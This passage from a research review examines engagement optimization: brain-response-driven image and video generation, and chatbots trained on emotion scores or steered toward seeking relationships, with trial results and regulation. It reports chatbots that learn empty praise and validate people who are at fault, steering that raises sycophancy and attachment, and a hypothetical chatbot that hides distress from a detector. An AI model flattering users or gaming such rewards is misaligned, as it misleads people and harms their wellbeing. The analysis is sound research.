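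A more informative experiment would recruit young people who already want to cut down on social media but cannot. Researchers could not ethically give them a more compulsive feed, but they could switch off autoplay or engagement ranking for a randomly chosen half. They could then record whether participants stopped when they intended to, and how they slept and felt over the following months.

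## Images and video made to drive predicted brain responses

Researchers have begun to steer image and video generators with software that predicts how a viewer's brain will respond. Unlike a social media feed, which can choose only among existing posts, a generator can make something new. So far, generated images have increased activity in the brain regions they were designed to target. Nobody has shown that they make people want to keep watching, though an obvious fear is that this method will produce content people cannot resist.

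### A model that predicts brain scans

A brain-encoding model takes what a person sees, hears or reads and predicts the brain activity that follows. Meta released one such model, TRIBE v2, in March 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), the model is meant to let neuroscientists test ideas without scanning people every time. Its licence forbids commercial use.

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, explain how it works. The inputs are video, sound and a transcript of any speech. Three existing AI models, one for each input, convert these into lists of numbers twice a second. Another network combines 100 seconds of these numbers and predicts the fMRI signal for each second. It covers 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and 8,802 small blocks of tissue in deeper regions.

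The project used 1,118 hours of brain scans from 720 people. The researchers trained the model on 452 hours from 25 people, who watched videos or listened to stories, and tested it on the other 695. Its predictions were best for people watching films in an especially powerful scanner, where they had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. A typical participant's own scan correlated about half as strongly with that average.

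The model has two limitations for predicting what people will want. Its predictions are two to three times weaker for deep brain regions, including the nucleus accumbens, which is closely involved in wanting. It also treats the brain as a passive observer, so it does not represent a viewer's decision to continue or stop.

### Using the prediction as a reward

An encoding model can supply the reward for an image generator in a simple loop:

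1. The generator makes an image.
2. The encoding model predicts the brain's response to it.
3. The software compares this prediction with a target, such as high activity in one region, and gives the image a score.
4. The software changes the image in a way that should raise the score, then returns to step 2.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used this loop to make still images for seven visual regions. Apart from a small penalty that discouraged fine-grained texture, the score was

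score = average predicted response in the target region − average predicted response in the rest of the cortex

The score subtracts the predicted response elsewhere from the predicted response in the target region, because some images excite much of the cortex at once. An image with a predicted response of 0.30 in the target region and 0.25 elsewhere scores 0.05, while one with 0.25 and 0.05 scores 0.20. Because the whole model is a network, the software can calculate how a slight change to any part of the image would affect the score. It made many such changes at once and repeated this step 3,000 times for each image.

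One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. The predicted responses are roughly in standard deviations from the average:

| Image | Predicted response in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.02 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.08 |
| Optimized pattern | 0.34 |

The optimized pattern contained shapes like eyes, noses and mouths, and its predicted response was about four times that of the photograph. But the comparison used only one photograph, and Bladon and Bent did not show the pattern to anyone in a scanner. A search this thorough can find patterns that score highly because the model is wrong, as well as patterns the brain would respond to strongly. When the researchers allowed colour, for example, the software added a fine texture that raised the prediction without making the image look more like a face.

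With a real brain, nobody can calculate how each pixel affects the response, so the software has to try images and learn from the results. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this with EEG. The reward is the similarity between the EEG response to an image and a target response. In one test, the software began with ten random images from a set of 600, then increasingly chose images that resembled those that had scored highest.

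Most of the *MindPilot* tests used simulated EEG. The simulated signals correlated with real recordings at about 0.34, close to the 0.39 the researchers estimated was achievable with such noisy data. They also tested the method on people, but in the emotion experiment, the reward came from participants' ratings of how pleasant they felt rather than from their brain activity.

Like the car trained on predicted pulse, a generator trained on predicted brain responses can exploit errors in the model that predicts them, but it has no viewer to manipulate. The risk to people begins when someone shows them the images or videos, or uses their own reactions as feedback for the generator.

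### Do real brains respond as predicted?

In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used an encoding model to generate images designed to activate five visual regions, including ones that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. They then showed the images to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in only one for the other.

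The researchers then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The targeted regions again tended to respond more, and the difference was significant in three of the five regions. This is good evidence that generated images can drive a chosen visual region, even in people whose scans the model has never used. However, this test compared the images with other generated images, so it does not show that they drive a region more strongly than ordinary photographs do.

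Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, made that comparison for the amygdala, a deep region involved in emotion. They scanned six new people while they looked at 65 images of each of five kinds:

| Images | Result in the amygdala |
|---|---|
| Photographs with predictions near zero | Baseline for comparison |
| Photographs with the highest predictions | Clearly above baseline |
| Generated to raise the response | Clearly above baseline, but no stronger than the best photographs |
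| Photographs with the lowest predictions | Below baseline |
| Generated to lower the response | Lower on average, but the difference could be due to chance |

The images generated to raise the response mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as wide smiles and open mouths. Searching a large photo library therefore worked about as well as generating new images. Chen and colleagues stopped each optimization early to keep the images varied, so longer optimization might have had a stronger effect. But the result is still a reason to doubt that a very high predicted response means a very high real one.

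### Personalized images and video

The amygdala images came from an average of eight people's models. Each person had already looked at thousands of photographs in a scanner. Chen and colleagues also used each person's model separately to personalize images for visual regions. The software generated images for each person, starting from the same 1,000 photographs, and the researchers kept the 50 with the highest predicted response in each region.

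In all six regions, each person's images resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. For the face area, two people's best images often featured young children, while another's showed groups of adults. These differences partly matched the differences between the photographs that best suited each person, so the generator probably did not produce them just by chance. But the researchers did not show the personalized images to the eight people, so this experiment did not test whether personalization makes real responses stronger.

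*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two-second videos. Its software describes each video with a list of attributes, such as subject, lighting and camera movement. It makes images from 20 descriptions, scores them by predicted brain response, keeps the best 30%, and recombines and randomly alters their descriptions to make the next set. After finding a good still image, it searches in the same way for the best movement to add.

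Movement raised the predicted response in every region tested, most strongly in a region that responds to motion. Videos made for a region involved in social perception showed people interacting. Tang and colleagues have scored these videos only with their encoding model, so it is still unknown whether the videos drive responses in real brains.

### Predicted responses and replayed moments

If strong predicted responses made video hard to resist, they might also predict which parts of ordinary videos people replay. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested this on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos. They describe the model as the version of TRIBE that won a 2025 competition, but the released files they name are from TRIBE v2.

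For each second, the researchers combined the predictions across the cortex into one number, the square root of the average squared response. They compared these numbers with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows how often viewers replay each part of a video. People often replay openings regardless of their content, so before comparing the two series, the researchers removed the gradual trend over the minute from both.

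The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack had a similar correlation, 0.040. Squaring the responses treats a fall in activity like a rise, which seems a poor way to measure attraction. But the researchers also found no clear relationship when they averaged the unsquared responses in parts of the cortex involved in value.

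Sahu and Pandey trained software to predict video replays from the full pattern of brain predictions. Its output had a correlation of 0.47 with replays of videos it had not seen, but so did a control that ignored the brain predictions and used the average replay curve of the other videos. With a stricter correction for timing, the software's predictions for one video matched other videos' replays as well as its own. A company that skipped these checks could easily mistakenly believe it had found a brain-based measure of engagement.

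The study is fairly convincing evidence against a strong relationship, though 48 videos are too few to rule out a correlation of around 0.1. Replays are also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people may replay a part because they missed a word.

### Forecasts from real brains

Studies that scanned real viewers have had more success. In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) scanned people's brains while showing them 32 YouTube videos. Participants had to watch the first few seconds of each video, then could stop. Activity in the nucleus accumbens during the first four seconds correlated at 0.46 with the video's daily views on YouTube.

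With only 32 videos, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.70. Still, a model based on four brain regions explained 28% of the variation in views, while participants' own choices and ratings did not forecast views. Participants' viewing times explained 35% of the variation in how much of a video YouTube's audience watched, and their brain activity explained only 16%. The brain data were therefore most useful for forecasting how often people started a video, which is further from compulsive use than being unable to stop.

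Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used scans of 40 people from the same video experiment to forecast the choices of 992 online participants. Accumbens activity again forecast which videos the online participants chose, while the scanned people's own choices did not. The forecasts worked about equally well whether or not the online participants were demographically similar to the scanned group. The researchers suggest that early emotional reactions are more widely shared than the later considerations that shape a choice.

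Some of these forecasts are weaker. *Your Brain on the Movies* describes an earlier EEG study in which brain activity during film trailers explained less than 2% of the variation in the outcomes it predicted, including box-office success.

Scans may have succeeded where TRIBE v2 failed partly because the version Sahu and Pandey used predicts activity only at the surface of the brain, which leaves out the nucleus accumbens. Another possible reason is that Tong and colleagues forecast which videos would be popular, which may be easier than forecasting which moments people will replay. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception* reports that similarity between 20 viewers' EEG signals predicted how engagement changed during a video.

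Sahu and Pandey suspect that the averaging is the cause. A model trained to predict the typical response may lose the small variations that show what holds people's attention. They tried to restore some of these by building separate models for four people, but the similarity of the predicted responses did not forecast replays either (−0.04). The clearest test would be to scan people watching the same 48 videos, then compare forecasts from their measured and predicted responses, with the accumbens included in both.

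### Seeing more and wanting more

A visual region's response mainly shows what someone is looking at. The face area responds to both a stranger's passport photo and a loved one's face, and a flickering checkerboard strongly drives early visual regions, although few people would choose to watch one for long. Even amygdala activity is ambiguous, because the amygdala responds to both frightening and happy faces. Maximizing these responses could make an image vivid or startling without making anyone want to see another.

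The nucleus accumbens is a more worrying target because its activity is related to what people choose, and wanting can grow without liking. But wanting to watch a good film is normal, so a strong accumbens response would not show compulsive use. *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* illustrates the problem. The researchers scanned people watching TikTok clips that the app had chosen for them, and found activity in two areas they had linked to self-stimulation in animals. However, they compared this activity with activity at rest, and randomly assembled clips activated similar areas.

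A better experiment would measure behaviour against people's own intentions. Researchers could randomly assign adults to one of three video feeds on the same topics: one optimized for predicted accumbens activity, one for activity in a visual region, and one not optimized for any brain response. Every evening, participants would say before watching when they planned to stop. Afterwards, they would rate their enjoyment and say whether they wished they had stopped sooner.

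| Result, compared with the ordinary feed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People plan to watch longer and enjoy it more | The videos are better |
| People enjoy it no more but often miss their planned stopping time | The feed increases wanting without liking |
| People keep trying to cut down over several weeks, fail, and lose sleep or neglect work | The feed causes compulsive use |

Researchers could scan some participants to confirm that the videos had the intended effect on the brain. If the visual feed raised activity in its target region but people still stopped watching when they had planned to, that would be direct evidence that driving a visual region is not enough to keep people watching longer than they intend. To protect participants, the researchers would have to limit daily viewing and withdraw anyone who began to lose sleep, so the study could detect early signs of compulsive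 use but not severe cases.

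## Chatbots trained on emotion scores

Unlike a video, a chatbot can ask people what is troubling them and adapt its replies to the answer. Since 2025, researchers have trained chatbots to increase a score for how the user feels. The experiments show that chatbots can learn to raise such a score, but they are very weak evidence that people benefit, because most of the users are simulated by other AI models.

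### A simulated user with a mood

The best-known method is reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards (RLVER). In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a small chatbot on conversations with a simulated user, which *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had introduced.

A language model plays this user. Its instructions give it a personality, a recent problem and a hidden intention, such as wanting help to reflect on its own behaviour. After each reply, it works through a fixed list of questions, including what the chatbot was trying to express and whether this fits the hidden intention. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points. The reward depends only on the last score:

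reward = final emotion score / 100

In one published conversation, the user has suggested an idea at a meeting, and the boss has cut them off and said it lacks depth. The user's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and determined support. With invented scores, the calculation might go like this:

| Chatbot's reply | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (Start of the conversation) | | 50 |
| Sympathises with the user for being shut down in public | +5 | 55 |
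| Says the user deserves to be heard | +7 | 62 |
| Offers to help prepare a talk with the boss or a second attempt | +3 | 65 |
| Praises the user's courage and calls it leadership | +9 | 74 |

The reward is 0.74. If the chatbot usually earns less than that, training makes replies like these more likely.

The chatbot never asked what the idea was, so it had no basis for judging whether the boss was right. Another version, trained without a step for planning its replies, suggested writing the idea down and going over it together. That might have revealed a weakness in the idea, but the simulated user answered that hearing that someone believed in them would feel even better.

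### What the training changed

The table compares the original chatbot with the best trained version, which wrote a private plan before each reply:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Emotional support: conversations that reached the top score | 2% | 42% |
| Emotional support: conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Casual chat: average final emotion score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
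| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Coding | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The chatbot's emotional-support score came close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time, and its other abilities changed little. But the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the user in both training and testing, so the chatbot may partly have learned what DeepSeek-V3 rates as comforting.

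The evidence that the simulated user resembles a person is limited. Zhang and colleagues found that its emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with a questionnaire used in counselling research, but DeepSeek-V3 also filled in the questionnaire. In a more useful check, four people read 100 conversations and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulation 85% of the time on average, but they were still guessing how a fictional character would feel. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found that the simulated ones were too cooperative, lacked realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback. Those conversations involved practical tasks rather than emotional support, but the same bias would make a chatbot seem more comforting than it is.

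### Does a rule-following user prevent reward gaming?

Wang and colleagues argue that their method reduces reward hacking. The simulated user derives its score through explicit steps that researchers can read, unlike an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number. A wide range of users also makes it harder for the chatbot to exploit one person's tastes. As evidence, they report that the trained chatbots did not earn higher scores simply by writing longer replies.

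The word "verifiable" comes from training on mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. A fictional person's mood has no correct answer. Researchers can check that the simulated user followed its instructions, but this does not show that the instructions reward the right thing.

Other shortcuts remain even when long replies are ruled out. During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as genuine empathy replacing low-effort advice, but praise can take little effort too. Their standard simulated user sometimes responded well to general encouragement that didn't address the user's goal. When they trained the best version with a stricter simulated user, its score reached only 66.4, perhaps because the chatbot rarely received enough reward to learn from. A user who is easy to please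 therefore seems to help training, but also increases the reward for empty encouragement.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested the method more directly. Of RLVER's 500 training users, 24.6% privately want validation. The researchers trained copies of a chatbot with different shares of these users, from none to 50%. They gave each copy 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of these posters to be in the wrong.

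The original chatbot told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, at 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. When people at fault asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong, the rate still rose by 11 points on average, only slightly less than the 13-point rise when they made no request.

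The chatbot became more lenient with everyone because it had no way to identify which users wanted validation. It did not become worse at telling who was at fault. Suppose it scores how blameless each poster seems and clears everyone above a threshold. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, lowering the threshold by 0.4 standard deviations would raise the share it clears from 61% to 75% among blameless posters, and from 34% to about 50% among those at fault. The results broadly followed this pattern.

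The emotion score was not essential to this effect, most of which remained when the researchers replaced the score with a general rating of the conversation. The problem came from who the users were and what pleased them, so developers could reduce it by changing the mix of users. The study used one main chatbot and mostly one simulator, but it is good evidence that explicit rules are not enough to prevent reward gaming.

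A more basic problem is that the simulation ends with the conversation, so the reward misses what happens to the user afterward. Suppose a real person in the example user's situation presents the same weak idea again and their boss humiliates them. The chatbot's reward is still 0.74. A frank reply that would have prevented this might have left the score at 55, for a reward of only 0.55. Stricter rules for updating the user's mood would not help, because the harm happens after the last update. A longer simulation would help only if it predicted the boss's reaction correctly.

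### Comparing replies and looking further ahead

Other researchers reward a reply for doing better than the alternatives. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained LUSTER, a system for practical tasks that users complete through conversation. At each turn, it produces several possible replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion that counts as +1, 0 or −1. Then

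emotion reward = (score of this reply − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a user is annoyed about a mistaken booking. Three replies leave them annoyed (−1), and a fourth calms them to neutral (0). The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth reply gets a reward of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The system is rewarded for the best of the four replies even though the user is not happy. When some users start out angry, this method is fairer than rewarding final mood, but it compares each reply with the other replies rather than with how the user felt before.

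LUSTER also receives a separate reward for completing the task. If it falsely told the user that it had corrected the booking, it might gain emotion reward but should lose the task reward. Feng and colleagues report that training with emotion improved both task success and users' ratings overall, but had mixed effects on how accurately the system conveyed information. Advice about a marriage or a career lacks the safeguard of a task reward, because a program can't check by the end of the conversation whether the advice worked.

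Several systems from 2026 try to include later effects in the reward. *MICA*, published in March 2026, combines immediate progress with delayed gains. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated user with separate scores for emotional relief and "cognitive growth", such as seeing a problem differently. Its method, NeMo, simulates the next few turns after a reply and rewards improvement in both scores.

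NeMo gives more weight to comfort when the user is very agitated or very subdued, and more weight to guidance in between. If comfort has a weight of 0.7 and guidance 0.3, a reply that improves the two scores by 10 and 20 gets a reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. If one score rises while the other falls, NeMo weights them equally, which Bo and colleagues say keeps a gain in one from making up for harm in the other. Equal weights only limit this, since a gain of 20 in one score and a loss of 10 in the other would still get a reward of 5.

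In this simulator, NeMo scored 89 for emotional relief and 69 for cognitive growth, compared with 74 and 60 for RLVER. Four human judges who compared whole conversations also preferred NeMo on most measures. This suggests looking ahead can improve a conversation. But NeMo worked best when it looked only two turns ahead, because with three it was harder to tell which reply had caused a change. Two turns usually take a few minutes, so the reward cannot include what happens the following week.

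Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, calculate how much a short view can miss. Their chatbot predicts how a reply will affect the user over the next n steps. If no single reward can exceed R, the error from ignoring everything later is at most

γⁿR/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and n = 3, the error could be as large as 97, when all future rewards together could add up to at most 100. Looking further ahead reduces this error but makes the predictions less reliable, so the researchers also chose to look only a short way ahead.

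### Hume AI

Hume AI, a New York company, uses recordings and judgements from real people. Its founder, Alan Cowen, is one of the psychologists who took the more optimistic view of what faces reveal. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?* (2022), Cowen asked what people's days would be like if algorithms aimed to improve their well-being rather than increase the time they spend on an app. He imagined a social media feed that treated anger as a sign that something was wrong, whereas Facebook had given angry reactions extra points.

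In *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Cowen said that well-being includes satisfaction with life as well as momentary happiness. He said people value a mix of emotions, including love and surprise, rather than a constant supply of funny videos. His approach was to measure all this as well as possible and then optimize for it.

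Hume's published method starts with a survey platform. Cowen said that hundreds of thousands of participants had talked to each other or to an AI, reacted to things or acted them out. They reported what they felt and what they thought others were feeling. Hume assigned the tasks at random so that its models would separate an expression from the age, sex or ethnicity of the people who most often make it. The models measure facial movements, tone of voice, and sounds such as laughs and sighs. Customers can link these measurements to an outcome, such as whether a driver is drowsy.

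This method collects expressions more carefully than filming a few volunteers does. But a developer could easily optimize for these momentary expressions and assume that life satisfaction will improve too.

More recently, Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* described a reward for voice assistants based on how human raters perceive the audio. The raters consider, for example, whether the assistant's delivery suited the moment and whether the assistant responded to what the user's voice conveyed. When the raters are not the people in the conversation, the assistant cannot raise the reward by making them dependent. But the reward doesn't measure whether the user's life improves, since the raters judge how well the assistant speaks.

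Hume also wants to keep this reward separate from the reward for completing a task, so that an assistant can't make up for abandoning the task by sounding warm. Measuring the two separately doesn't guarantee this, because a developer might still add the scores. Suppose an assistant that gives up politely scores 0.2 for the task and 1.0 for warmth, while one that solves most of the problem in a flat voice scores 0.7 and 0.4. The assistant that gives up has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. Requiring at least 0.5 on the task would rule it out.

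In January 2026, Google DeepMind hired Cowen and several Hume engineers as part of a licensing agreement. Hume continued under a new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger, and in October it still offered software to measure facial and vocal expressions.

### Evidence of long-term benefit

Neither Hume's published research nor RLVER and its successors appear to include a trial in which a chatbot trained on emotion scores improved real people's lives over months. Their evidence comes from simulated users, AI judges and people who rated conversations. The methods may work, but a high emotion score is not yet a good reason to expect lasting benefit.

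*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. It proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being, using delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward goals. Users could choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and could overrule its objections. The proposal is sensible, partly because it lets people decide in advance how much disagreement they want. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes are hard to train on.

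### Laws on sensing emotion

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the weak scientific basis of such systems, the variation in emotional expression between cultures and situations, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or between schools and students.

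The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an employer may not use webcams or voice analysis to track the emotions of call-centre staff, but the ban does not apply to software that infers emotion only from text. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that people use at home, or one trained, as in RLVER, on written conversations with simulated users. A separate provision prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a regulator would have to show both the manipulation and the harm.

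China's rules deal more directly with companionship. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally, including through text. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and get separate consent to train models on users' conversations. The final measures took effect in July 2026, and some details may differ from the draft.

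The EU restricts emotion sensing in places where people cannot easily refuse it, while the Chinese draft required it as a protection. Both positions are reasonable, because the same measurement can be used as a warning or as a training target. A chatbot that detects signs of distress might suggest a break, ask directly about suicide or bring in a human. But when those signs are a training target, the chatbot learns to reduce them whether or not the person recovers.

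Suppose 100 users are in distress, and a detector flags 80 of them. If the chatbot helps 20 people recover, the detector will flag about 64 of the remaining 80. If the chatbot instead steers people away from talking about their feelings, the detector might flag only 50 of the 100. A company that trained its chatbot to minimize flags would therefore reward the second approach, although it helps nobody. The detector would also become less useful as a warning. The company could avoid this incentive by keeping the detector's output out of training, but it would still need to check how many distressed users the detector misses, for example through follow-up interviews.

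## A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

An emotion score covers only the conversation itself, so learning what happens afterwards requires following real people for several weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two such trials with a chatbot they could adjust to seek a relationship with users more or less strongly. The more relationship-seeking versions were more appealing at first and left people slightly more attached, but did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. This combination is worrying, though it is still far from compulsive use.

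### Setting the strength

The main trial began with 2,028 adults who, as a group, resembled the UK population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed to the end. In the second trial, 1,506 other people talked to it in a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with one of five levels of relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either UK policy or personal topics, such as health and relationships, and varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

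The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta released for others to download and modify. Such a model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues added another list, the steering vector v, at the 31st layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

The strength λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For example, if the activations were just three numbers, (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), and v were (0.4, 0.1, −0.2), then λ = 0.5 would give (0.4, −0.95, 0.4), λ = −1 would give (−0.2, −1.1, 0.7), and λ = 0 would change nothing.

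The researchers found v using nearly 16,000 pairs of AI-written replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but in one the AI sought a relationship and in the other it avoided one. Training adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

Users can override an instruction to be warm, so the chatbot was steered instead, even though an instruction would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different style, chatbots that relied on instructions shifted their behaviour by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and no less coherent.

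Steering also made the chatbot more sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5 (the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ). The trials therefore cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of unjustified agreement.

### What changed over the month

The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths (0.5 and 1) with the two relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). All ratings are in points out of 100, except the two health scores.

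| Measure | Average difference | What happened to the difference |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Pleasant mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Shrank |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the end |
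| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Compared only at the end |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) | Compared only at the end |

Engagement ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbot fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while those of the relationship-avoiding one rose by 0.19. The rise accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing between the two. If both trends continued, the gap would disappear after about 12 more conversations, though it might well level off first. Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences in single conversations, when relationship-seeking looks best. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such preferences overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking in the long run.

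Only the people who discussed personal topics reported their mood before and after each conversation. The mood benefit faded by 0.12 points per conversation with the relationship-seeking chatbot and by 0.04 with the other, so the difference between them shrank by about 1.5 points over the month. A system rewarded for mood after each conversation would probably still have favoured relationship-seeking at the end of the month, although relationship-seeking had not improved people's health.

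Sadness at parting grew in every group, and the researchers' estimates imply an increase of about 2.5 points a week at the highest strength and 1.3 at the lowest. People felt less and less understood over the same weeks, and the decline was steeper with the relationship-seeking chatbot. Kirk and colleagues point out that human relationships also lose their novelty, but that healthy ones deepen as they bring benefits.

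People who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their intentions at the start. A single conversation had no clear effect on intentions a month later.

The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. On the last day, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time without extra pay, and 44% did so. The rate was highest at a strength of 0.5, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not clearly differ on average. This test gives weaker support for the effect of relationship-seeking than the questionnaires do.

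Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of about 0.5, and people liked the chatbot less at full strength. A developer who maximized engagement would therefore tend to stop near the strength that creates the most attachment. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be close to the peak.

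The two health scores combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects over a month. However, this result compares a warm chatbot with a cold one, so it does not show what would have happened without a chatbot.

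The topic of conversation seemed to matter slightly more. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy, a difference about as large as the gain from leaving Facebook for six weeks. But the people who discussed personal topics did no worse than those who had only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking about personal problems may have taken time from something more useful rather than harmed people directly.

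### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions. To find them, Kirk and colleagues estimated each person's trend in liking from daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and their trend in wanting from weekly ratings of sadness at parting.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
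| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of "dependency formation". This figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who used a relationship-avoiding chatbot. The effect of relationship-seeking is the difference between the two groups, which epidemiologists often express as the number needed to harm:

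number needed to harm = 1/(share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

The published results imply that about 25.4% of people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot were cases, compared with 21.0% of those who used a relationship-avoiding one. That is about one extra case for every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking version (1/(0.254 − 0.210) ≈ 23). Most of the cases among its users would probably have occurred with the relationship-avoiding version too.

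This result is only just statistically significant. The researchers tested only for an increase, and found that if relationship-seeking had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 2.5% of the time. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 5%, the usual cut-off. The evidence is stronger when relationship-seeking is combined with personal topics, as in real companion apps. This combination produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with a relationship-avoiding chatbot that discussed policy.

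The classification also uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 10 to 11 would count the same as someone whose ratings changed by 40 points in the same directions.

### Is this dependence?

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. This claim is stronger than the trials can support.

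Sadness at parting is a mild and ambiguous measure of wanting, since people are also sad to finish a good television series. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so some of it may reflect ordinary sadness at an ending rather than a growing urge to talk.

The design also left little room for compulsive use. The researchers paid participants to have one short conversation a day, so nobody could stay up late chatting or keep returning after resolving to stop. They did not assess anyone for a clinical disorder. The trial found a lack of benefit rather than clear harm, though people returning to a chatbot despite harm would be a serious concern. Kirk and colleagues think it may be more accurate to say that such conversations displace healthier activities.

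Comparisons between the two trials are weaker still because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one or the other. People who talked to the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who talked to it once, and they were more interested in future AI companionship. But those who agreed to a month of daily conversations may have been more interested in chatbots from the start. The comparisons between different strengths do not have this problem.

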